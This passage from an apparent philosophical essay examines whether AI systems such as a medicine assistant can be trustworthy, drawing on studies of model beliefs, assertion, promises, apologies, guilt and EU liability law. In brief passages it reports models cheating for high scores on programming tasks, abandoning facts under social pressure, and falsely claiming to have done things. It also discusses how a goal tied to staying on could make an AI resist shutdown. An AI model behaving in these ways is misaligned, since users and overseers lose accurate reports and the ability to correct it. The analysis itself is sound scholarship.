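Lying supports the belief condition, because a listener still has reason to feel betrayed by a liar who gets the facts muddled and tells the truth by accident. Pritchard also uses a harder case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist science teacher teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. She believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Pritchard imagines a pupil who was raised as a creationist, gave up creationism because of her lessons, and then found out that the teacher didn't believe what she taught. He thinks the pupil would feel betrayed, although everything the teacher said was accurate.

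He also grants that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. Lackey used the case to show that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who lacks it. A teacher can therefore be accurate without believing what she says, but her pupils lose a safeguard. If a new school board ordered the staff to teach creationism, a teacher who believed in evolution might refuse, while this one would gladly comply. Her pupils were depending on the curriculum, though they thought they were depending on her judgement. Likewise, if the assistant believes nothing, the man depends entirely on the process that produces its advice and on the company that can change that process overnight.

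Whether the teacher betrayed anyone also depends on what she committed herself to. Pritchard thinks that even Hawley's theory, which ignores motives, supports his condition, because informants commit themselves to the truth of what they assert. But a teacher might commit herself only to teaching what biologists have established, and this teacher did teach that. If a pupil asked whether she believed it herself and she said yes, she would betray that pupil's trust. An assistant that reports what is in the leaflet in the box may not need to believe it either, but if it adds "I'm sure", it also claims to be confident.

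### Whether models only mimic understanding

Pritchard supports his claim about mimicry with work from 2019 to 2025, including a 2019 article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and a 2023 newspaper essay by Noam Chomsky and colleagues. He acknowledges some dissent and refers readers to a 2023 survey. Much of this work predates the models people now use, and newer evidence makes the claim harder to defend without qualification.

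Some of that evidence comes from inside the models. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a language model that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models can follow the changing states of things in a story better than people can, but it also describes earlier failures. In one, a model predicted routes through a city almost perfectly while its internal map made no spatial sense. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the internal model behind them is sound.

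Other researchers have looked for something like belief. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two of Meta's Llama models. Marks and Tegmark found that part of the models' internal activity tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This partly addresses the warning in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

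Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs from the outside. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. One was whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and another was whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. In the third, the models predicted the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 different prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. If a model has a belief about the case, a single number should explain all its answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, they related it to the probability p of a "yes" by

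log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × log[z/(1 − z)]

where a and b are constants for each prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, when guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. On that view, the strongest models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. Pritchard could reply that a good mimic of a consistent person would be consistent too. But the mimic would need some state that functioned as a belief across many different tasks, and a thermometer has no such state.

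Other experiments show how easily models abandon what they seem to believe. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got models to agree that they and the researcher were partners who needed shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. Some models denied it. Some newer models resisted for longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models gave up basic facts. Giving in does not prove that a model had no belief, since people also agree aloud with things they do not believe to keep a friend. Still, a model that gives up basic facts under pressure might also give in to a man who presses it to approve a second sleeping pill.

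None of this shows that language models understand what they write as people do. But Pritchard needs the stronger claim that they are not the kind of thing that could believe what they say, and the evidence no longer supports stating that as fact.

### It is raining, but I don't believe it

A model might have beliefs without grasping that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true at once, since it often rains without our knowing. The sentence is absurd because asserting the first half implies a belief that the second half denies.

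In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models recognise Moore's paradox. A fictional speaker called Robin made 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", followed by "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models judged whether Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless "but that's okay" most often, the contradictory "but it isn't" least often, and Moore's "but I don't believe that" in between, as people do.

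Rewording the sentence made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words. In another version, Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added the second half as a comment. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it, so the oddness should disappear. Acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 40 percentage points when models answered directly and by 53 when they reasoned first, far more than acceptance of the control sentences did.

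Zheng and colleagues then looked at how the models reached these judgements. They asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situation Robin was probably in, given something Robin had said. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot believe it. Most models expected Robin to say that it was not safe, following the rule that people assert only what they believe. Yet when Robin said "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that", many of the same models thought this could well be Robin's situation, even though their other answers implied that Robin would never say that there. Having the models reason before answering made these mismatches more common. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time.

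Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. This supports Pritchard's talk of mimicry on one narrow point. But every question was about Robin, so the experiment does not show whether models believe their own assertions. It also left out the largest commercial models. No people did the speaker and listener tasks, so people might be inconsistent too.

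### Informing people without believing

Even if the assistant has no beliefs, its advice might work much like an assertion. Some philosophers call this quasi-assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) explains that if Freiman and Miller are right, passengers may need only a reliable link between the facts and the words, in which case the employee's belief contributes nothing to what they learn.

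Almotahari rejects this parallel. People pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires "discursive respect", a disposition to take proper account of what the listener wants to know and answer accordingly. In a shared activity, anyone who shows this respect deserves it in return. Almotahari argues that we do not owe it to language models, so they must lack it and must pass on information differently from us. They may be more like clocks, which let people learn the time without vouching for it.

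The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a model to what the model can do. The assistant may already adapt its answer to the man's reason for asking, though a critic could say that this is a thin kind of discursive respect that creates no obligation. Even if Almotahari is right, people could still learn from a model, as they learn a great deal from clocks.

Williams and Bayne think chatbots do something close to "proto-assertion", their term for what a toddler does when she says "zoo!" in answer to a question about her day. She has not quite made an assertion, because she only partly understands her words and their effect on others. Chatbots are similar but have a different mix of abilities. Williams and Bayne consider an objection from Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that asserters must have something to lose when people stop believing them. A thermometer that recalibrates itself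 after enough complaints loses nothing. Williams and Bayne grant that chatbots may not be fully answerable in this way, but count that as one missing feature among several. Their view fits the mixed evidence well, but leaves open how far the man can rely on a proto-assertion about his blood thinner.

Another possibility is that the company makes the assertion and the assistant is its mouthpiece, as when a father sends his young daughter to a shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that, with most chatbots, nobody has a particular answer in mind for the machine to pass on. The idea works better when an organisation endorses in advance everything its system says, as a company that sells a medication aid comes close to doing.

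Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes the term "AI-testimony" for what people learn from such machines. Someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if an AI generates a true statement and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the person experiences it much as they would a human's statement. Recorded train announcements do not count, because a person composed them. Freiman holds the many people behind the system responsible for whether its statements are true. But the definition is too generous, because it does not require reliability. If the assistant guessed how long the man should wait between doses and happened to be right, he would count as knowing it.

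Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new terms do much to answer practical questions, such as when to rely on an AI system. Bell suggests reasoning about these systems as if they were human informants, without claiming that they are. The man's daughter could then compare two medical chatbots as she would compare two doctors, by asking how often each had been right. She would have to drop the comparison where chatbots and doctors differ. For example, a doctor's frank manner may be some evidence of honesty, but a chatbot's comes from training.

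### Promises and the means to keep them

Searle held that promising presupposes being able to do what one promises, so a promise can fail whatever the speaker intends. Many chatbots run only when a user writes to them, so if one says "I'll remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of their replies. They promised something they could not do in 37.2% and claimed to have done it already in 8.7%. The automatic checker was sometimes too strict, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after allowing for that. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also served as the judge, failed in only 4.4% and usually admitted that it could not do what the user asked.

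Telling the small models when they would run reduced their failures to 25.0%. This information made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because some still promised reminders without setting them.

If the medicine assistant sets the six o'clock reminder, the man will get it whether or not the assistant intends anything. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. A timer that nobody can cancel would meet that definition. But without an intention behind the reminder, the man has nobody who will find another way if the first one fails. If the power goes off at half past five, a timer will not go off, but a daughter who has promised to remind him will telephone. An assistant that kept track of the goal and sent a message to his phone instead would have a functional substitute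 for her intention.

People also owe each promise to a particular person, who can release them from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether AI agents respect this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person concerned released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned first, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them they could, and nearly all obeyed a bystander who reinstated one. Such an assistant might cancel the man's reminder because a visiting neighbour said he didn't need it. On Hawley's theory, an assistant is trustworthy only if it has commitments to keep. It is hard to see this assistant as committed to the man if it gives his word no more weight than his neighbour's, though the company's commitment to him is much clearer.

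### An apology followed by better advice

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold. They contrast these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including accepting responsibility, naming the harm, committing to reform and feeling emotions such as guilt. An apology can be genuine without all of them.

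In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry to hear that" and then asked what the topic had been. It did not yet have enough information to determine whether it had made a mistake. Someone who apologised to everyone who complained would only be placating them.

Magnus and colleagues accept quasi-assertion for the sake of argument, but not quasi-apology. The man can learn something about his tablets by treating "Take it with food" as an assertion, but if he treats "I'm sorry" as an apology, he only imagines a remorseful speaker. A real apology also repairs a relationship, which requires each side to recognise the other as responsible for its actions and able to change.

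Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the man to take two tablets instead of one. His daughter notices, the assistant apologizes, and it never repeats the mistake. Magnus and colleagues would reply that better performance does not show a change of heart. They are right if the improvement came from an update the company happened to install that night, because it would then be unrelated to the apology.

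Their reply is less convincing if the same process produced both the apology and the change in behaviour. The assistant might check its advice against the prescription, find the error, store an instruction to check every dose in future, and apologise because it had found the error. If the man complained about correct advice, it would not apologise. He could then infer from its "sorry" that something had gone wrong and was unlikely to happen again. Magnus and colleagues accept that future chatbots might give credible signals of this kind, which would supply something like Smith's commitment to reform. Their argument that the pretence has no practical use therefore applies only to chatbots that apologise indiscriminately.

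The assistant might still feel no regret. The emotion patterns that Anthropic found do not settle this, because, as *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) points out, they may only reproduce regularities in how people write about emotion. The man is safer with an assistant that has corrected its error than with a remorseful pharmacist who repeats hers. But he may also want someone to admit wronging him. The company can do that, since it sold him the device and can accept the blame, and the people who run it can feel regret.

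## What feelings do to keep people trustworthy, and what can do that work for machines

A patient who cares only about getting the right tablets still has a reason to care what his pharmacist feels. He cannot watch her fill the box, and if she makes a mistake, he may take the wrong tablets before anyone notices. He has to predict what she does when nobody is watching, and her feelings help him predict it. A pharmacist who would feel dreadful about harming a patient has a reason to read the label twice even when no inspector could find out, while one who fears only the inspector does not.

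Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, treated law and morality as two sets of incentives. The law threatens sanctions, while morality discourages bad acts through guilt and disapproval and encourages good ones through praise and good feelings. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, draw on psychology to distinguish guilt, which needs no audience, from shame, which depends on other people's disapproval. The two can prompt opposite responses to the same mistake. A pharmacist who realises she has handed out the wrong strength of a drug may telephone the patient out of guilt, or alter the record for fear of shame.

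### Frank's commitment theory

The American economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions around the problem of trusting people we cannot watch. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, illustrates the problem with two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One will cook and the other will keep the books, so each could easily cheat the other. If both are purely self-interested, each expects the other to cheat and the restaurant never opens, although both could have made an honest profit. Both would gain if they could bind themselves in advance not to cheat, and Frank called the difficulty of doing so the commitment problem.

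A promise may not be enough to establish trust. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would release his victim if he could be sure that she would not go to the police. She swears that she won't, but once she is free, she will lose nothing by breaking her word. Schelling suggested that she could confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that he could expose her if she reported him, but few victims have such a crime to confess.

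Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that feelings can bind people to behave honestly. Guilt makes cheating painful at once, whereas the damage to a cheat's reputation comes later, if it comes at all. A bookkeeper who would feel guilty about stealing from a friend is a safe partner even when the theft would go unnoticed. But the friend has to be able to tell that the bookkeeper would feel this way. Frank observed that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where trust is needed.

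The theory therefore claims that feelings bind people and that others can tell when they do. The second claim is easier to attack. If signs of conscience win people partners, a cheat born able to fake them easily would do very well. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out that such a trait should spread through the population, which would make the signs worthless. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's 1988 book, also doubts that emotion is hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy.

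Frank argued that honest people and cheats can coexist. When nearly everyone is honest, nobody bothers to look for signs of conscience, so cheats prosper. When cheats are common, honest people take more trouble to find one another and prosper by working together. But *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race in which people get better at deceiving as others get better at detecting deception, and either side could gain the advantage.

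Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, think that Frank's account has merit but does not adequately explain why guilt evolved. That dispute matters less to the patient, because guilt could restrain his pharmacist today whatever its origin. Collins's other doubt matters more to him: people also behave well because they calculate that someone may find out, and in some cases this calculation can have the same effect as emotion.

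### Guilt and fines in a trust game

A simple game shows how guilt and calculation compare. The trustor has 10 euros and may send them to the trustee. If she does, the experimenter triples the money, and the trustee either returns 15 of the 30 euros or keeps everything. If he returns 15, they each have 15 euros, which is 5 more than the trustor started with. But a trustee who cares only about money will keep all 30. A trustor who foresees this will send nothing, and both will end up with less than the 15 euros they could have had.

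Now suppose the trustee would feel guilty about keeping the money, and let G be the sum he would pay to avoid that feeling. Keeping everything is worth 30 − G to him and returning half is worth 15, so he returns half when G is greater than 15.

A fine can have the same effect. If the fine is F and the chance of detection is d, keeping everything is worth 30 − dF euros on average. The trustee stands to gain 15 euros by keeping everything, so with a fine of 60 euros he returns the money if the chance of detection is above 25%. At 30% the expected fine is 18 euros, while at 20% it is only 12 euros and he keeps the money.

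The trustee motivated by guilt and the one motivated by fear of a fine both hand over 15 euros, so the trustor cannot tell them apart by the result. But they would let her down in different circumstances. The frightened one keeps the money if the chance of detection falls below 25%, or if he has no money to pay a fine. The guilty one does not care about detection, but he may persuade himself that the trustor is rich and won't miss the money. He might also keep it if every sum in the game were a hundred times larger, because he would then gain 1,500 euros by keeping everything and his guilt might not grow in proportion. So even a trustor who cares only about results benefits from knowing the trustee's motive, because she can better judge when he might keep the money.

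Guilt may also depend on what the trustor expects. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people try to avoid the guilt of letting others down, and that this helps to explain why talking beforehand can encourage cooperation even in a game that people play only once. Suppose a trustee can keep 15 euros or return them to the trustor, and feels 1.20 euros' worth of guilt for every euro by which he falls short of her expectations. If she is certain he will return the money, he would feel 18 euros' worth of guilt for keeping it, so he returns it. If she thinks there is only an even chance, she expects 7.50 euros on average, and he keeps the money because his guilt is worth only 9 euros. By promising to return it, he raises her expectations and therefore the guilt he would feel for breaking his word.

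Guilt and fines can add up. Guilt worth 8 euros and an expected fine of 12 would each be too little to stop the trustee from keeping the money, but together they exceed the 15 needed. However, Ayres and colleagues discuss the possibility that legal rules "crowd out" the satisfaction people get from behaving well voluntarily, and fines might weaken guilt in the same way. If the fine made the trustee see the matter as a business decision and cut his guilt from 8 to 2, the total would be 14, and he would keep the money.

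### How well people can see sincerity

In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise a trustworthy partner. They had 99 students who had not met before talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students knew that each of them would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in which both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators received 2 dollars each and two defectors 1 dollar each, but a defector who met a cooperator received 3 dollars and left the cooperator with nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Players could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. The students' 198 predictions of one another's choices were more accurate than chance.

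Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled this experiment with five similar ones, three of them their own. They left out players who openly said they would defect, whom partners always predicted correctly. Among the rest, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who later cooperated as for partners who defected. For example, players who expected cooperation from 60% of defectors would have expected it from about 77% of cooperators. Results varied considerably between experiments, and in one of the six there was no sign that players could tell who would cooperate.

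Even this slight ability can be worth having. In the trust game, the trustor profits on average only if more than two thirds of trustees return the money, because 15 × 2/3 = 10. If 65% of them would return it and she sends money to everyone, she loses a little on average. If she instead talks to them first, judges them as accurately as the players in the last example, and sends money only to those she expects to return it, about 70% of them will. She then gains an average of about half a euro each time she sends money.

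However, people may need to know what they are judging. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only afterwards told them about the game. About two thirds of the students' choices were cooperative, but their conversation partners could not predict those choices better than chance. This may be because Frank's students could discuss the game and hear one another's promises, whereas these students had only small talk to judge by.

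Manson and colleagues also tested four gestures that an earlier study by DeSteno and colleagues had linked to less generous play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of them predicted who would defect. In the earlier study, people also expected a humanoid robot to be less generous when its operators made it perform these four gestures than when it made other movements. They were judging its character by gestures that had no feeling behind them and that may not be reliable signs even in people.

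People do little better at telling whether a particular statement is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who judged statements as they heard them, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their accuracy corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4, on the scale that Sparks and colleagues used.

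Felt sincerity is therefore hard to check in people as well as machines. A patient should not put much weight on his impression that his pharmacist cares about him. Her record over several years and the risk of losing her licence are better evidence that she is trustworthy. The elderly man can look for the same kinds of evidence about his assistant. But the pharmacist's guilt might still protect her patient if the other safeguards failed, and nobody has shown that the assistant feels guilt.

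### Trained dispositions in place of guilt

In the trust game, guilt is useful because it opposes the temptation to keep the money, so a machine without that temptation would not need guilt. A program that plays the trustee has no use for the 15 euros. If its developers have trained it to return them, it may do so whether or not anyone is watching. The medicine assistant has no reason to steal tablets, or to hurry through a question to get home sooner.

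But training can also create temptations. A model that developers reward for high scores may cheat to get them, as Claude did on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. If the company rewards the assistant for keeping the man talking, a longer conversation plays the same role as the 15 euros. Developers can counter this by rewarding the assistant for admitting mistakes and penalising it for misleading users. Like G in the game, the resulting disposition protects the man only while it is stronger than whatever else the training has encouraged.

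Such a disposition may not extend to situations unlike those in its training, and a test may not reveal this. Guilt, by contrast, can follow a mistake that nobody foresaw and lead the person who made it to confess. Failures of a trained disposition can also be much more widespread. A pharmacist who stops caring endangers her own customers, but a bad update could change every copy of the assistant on the same night.

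Fining a machine cannot make up for a disposition it lacks. The trustee in the game fears losing 60 euros because he could spend them, but the assistant owns nothing. A threat to switch it off would deter it only if it had a goal it could not achieve while off. Giving it such a goal would be a poor way to make it safer, because it would also have a reason to resist when its owner wanted to switch it off. Sanctions therefore have to target the people and companies that make or use the assistant.

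### Holding makers and deployers to account

A company's calculation resembles the trustee's. Suppose a fault in the dosing advice will cause harm worth 2 million euros, and finding and fixing it before the assistant goes on sale would cost 1 million. If victims can trace only a third of the harm to the device, the company expects to pay about 670,000 euros in compensation, so a company that cared only about money would leave the fault alone. If victims can trace 60%, the company expects to pay 1.2 million euros, and fixing the fault is cheaper.

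Audits can help people trace a larger share of the harm. An auditor might compare the assistant's stored advice with its users' prescriptions, repeat old questions after each update, and find out who approved the release. The auditor can do this without knowing whether the assistant means well, but needs the records. Ayres and colleagues note that fear of shame can make people try harder to avoid detection, and the same is probably true of companies. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to hand over may therefore miss the worst cases.

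The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that close monitoring leaves less room for trust. But auditors monitor the assistant for the man, so if he trusts them, he can stop checking it himself.

The European Union first recommended this kind of accountability and then began to require it. The 2019 guidelines that Ryan criticised are voluntary. One of their seven requirements is accountability, which includes making systems open to audit and offering redress when something goes wrong. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and cites the guidelines in its preamble. It places separate duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. A home-care agency that used the assistant to look after its clients would be a deployer, but the elderly man would not, because he uses it privately.

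The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

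The Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, but these high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It would probably apply to the assistant if regulators treated it as a medical device, and the man would then have to wait more than a year and a half for the protection.

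The AI Act does not give him a right to compensation either, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive could. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. He would have to show that the device was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone had been careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect once he has shown that one is likely. The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the device was sound when he bought it if the fault came from a later update under the maker's control.

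The directive covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to property. For other losses, a victim may have to prove that the company was negligent, which depends on what it should have foreseen and prevented.

Neither kind of claim depends on whether the machine felt malice or could feel guilt. But a case based on foreseeability is harder to win when a system does something nobody had seen before, and a suit brought after the harm can at best deter the next failure.

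### Whether the word "trustworthy" lets makers escape blame

Ryan objected that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. At least one company has tried to shift blame onto a machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The British Columbia tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to compensate the passenger.

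The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be trustworthy. The airline would have owed the passenger the same money whether or not anyone called the chatbot trustworthy. Such cases depend on whom the law holds responsible. A legislature would do far more to help makers escape blame by letting machines take on liability in their own right, as Bryson warned, than anyone does by calling machines trustworthy.

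The word might still do harm in cases that never reach a tribunal. If the elderly man thinks of his assistant as a trustworthy friend that made an honest mistake, he may forgive it and tell nobody. The company then hears about fewer errors and pays for less of the harm. In the dosing example, a fall in the share of harm traced, from 60% to a third, made the fault not worth fixing. On this reading, Ryan's objection is a prediction about how people will behave, and it could be wrong. Customers might complain more about a device that its maker had advertised as trustworthy, and quote the advertisement in their complaints.

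Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, repeat other scholars' suspicion that the EU uses the vocabulary of trust to persuade people to use AI more and so release its economic value. They would still keep the word. Like Song, they apply it to a network that includes the people behind the technology, and they think regulation should cover everyone who builds a system or produces the information it uses.

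Members of a network can also escape blame by passing it to one another. If the assistant gives the man the wrong dose, the company that sold it may blame the laboratory that trained its language model, and the laboratory may blame the company's added instructions. The Product Liability Directive addresses this by making each company liable for all of the damage when both are liable for it. The man can then claim the full amount from either one, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves.

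## How users come to feel that a machine is trustworthy

The law can compensate the elderly man only after his assistant has harmed him. Each morning he must decide whether to follow its advice, and because he cannot inspect its training or error records, he relies on his impression of it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how such impressions form and why they can be wrong.

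### From cue to behaviour

The review draws on a model of trust in organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. In this case, the man first forms an impression of how trustworthy the assistant is from cues such as a warm voice, a fluent answer or a familiar brand. If the impression is good, he adopts an attitude of trust, a willingness to depend on the assistant when he can't be sure of the outcome. This attitude then leads him to act, for instance by taking the tablet the assistant recommends.

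An assistant's actual trustworthiness affects a user's attitude only through what the user notices of it. Engineers can make the assistant accurate, but they cannot build in the user's trust, because the user has to infer that the assistant deserves it. People make such inferences quickly and from minimal cues. They judge a stranger's competence and morals this way, and good looks can mislead them. Even a system's accuracy, which sounds objective, seems higher to some observers than to others. Many developers have tried to earn trust by making systems explain their decisions, but Everett and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether this works.

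Gulati (2026) argues in *Earned, Not Manufactured* that regulators overlook how users come to trust chatbots. That trust often comes from human-like cues, cognitive biases and the design of the conversation, all of which can influence users whether or not the chatbot meets any standard. Policies, however, tend to define trust in terms of transparency, accountability and human oversight.

People may think well of a system but still avoid it because new technology makes them anxious or because too much is at stake. Others use systems they say they distrust. Surveys can hide these differences between attitude and use, because many questionnaires mix statements about the machine ("The system is reliable") with statements about the user's attitude ("I trust the system"). Neither kind of statement measures whether the user will follow the system's advice.

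### Performance trust and moral trust

People who say they trust an AI system may mean that it works well or that it is in some sense good. Everett and colleagues call these performance trust and moral trust, a distinction they take from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire measures performance trust with words such as "skilled" and moral trust with phrases such as "has integrity".

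Moral trust covers both ethics and sincerity. Sincerity is part of moral trust, rather than trust in a machine's skill, because a skilled machine can still be insincere. A user might find that an assistant's advice is always right and still suspect that its "I'm so glad you told me" is fake. Sincerity mattered less for earlier software, such as route planners, which did not claim to have feelings.

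Both kinds of trust are judgements the user makes. Users can have moral trust in a machine that has no morals, provided they treat it as something that could mean well or badly. A questionnaire that finds high moral trust therefore doesn't measure whether the machine has goodwill, under any definition philosophers have proposed.

People weigh performance and morality differently for different machines. A preprint described in the review covered 20 AI systems and found that performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A separate meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust in automated vehicles better than trust in social robots and chatbots. The medicine assistant does a technical job but behaves like a companion, so users may judge it partly on its manner even when they most need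 to know whether it is accurate.

The balance may also depend on language. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, point out that the Yoruba translation of "trust" means dependability, while the Tswana translation means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. An international survey of trust could therefore measure something close to performance trust in one country and moral trust in another.

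### Treating a program as a person

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentences for keywords and used simple rules to turn them into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy, though it had no information about what unhappiness is. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after exchanging a few messages with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words sound human is now called the ELIZA effect.

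In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different one did, much as a guest praises a meal more warmly to the cook than to a friend. Participants denied that they would be polite to a machine.

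So people can follow a social rule without holding the belief that would justify it. The elderly man may sincerely say that his assistant is only a machine, and still hesitate to contradict it after it gives him a kind reply. An on-screen notice that the assistant has no feelings could correct a false belief, but it might not change this habit.

Ordinary speech follows the same pattern. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural and sensible sentence, but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. This counts against Metzinger's charge of conceptual nonsense, at least as a claim about ordinary usage. If trusting an AI had sounded to participants like the same kind of mistake as calling a number blue, they should have rejected all three sentences.

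The result does not show that anyone *should* trust AI. The participants might have taken "trust" to mean "rely on", as people do when they say they trust their car. They might also have been reporting what Coeckelbergh called quasi-trust, a response to a human-like appearance. Ryan could still say this trust is misplaced.

### Following an adviser one distrusts

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tests whether people who think less of an AI adviser are also less influenced by it. In the first study, 189 people in Britain considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice, either selfish or altruistic, and marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half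 the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or Shields made no significant difference. Yet they rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

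A second study gave some of its 490 participants good reason to distrust the machine. Participants asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who were not doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the helpful one at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma that participants had already answered. Participants changed their answers by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and the earlier bad answers did not make the advice significantly less persuasive. After reading the advice, people who had seen the useless version raised their rating to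 about zero.

In a third study, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, but obviously absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough.

Other research also finds that people follow AI advice as readily as human advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures (2026)*, a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that they generally trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards an AI's advice. In a dissertation of four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were.

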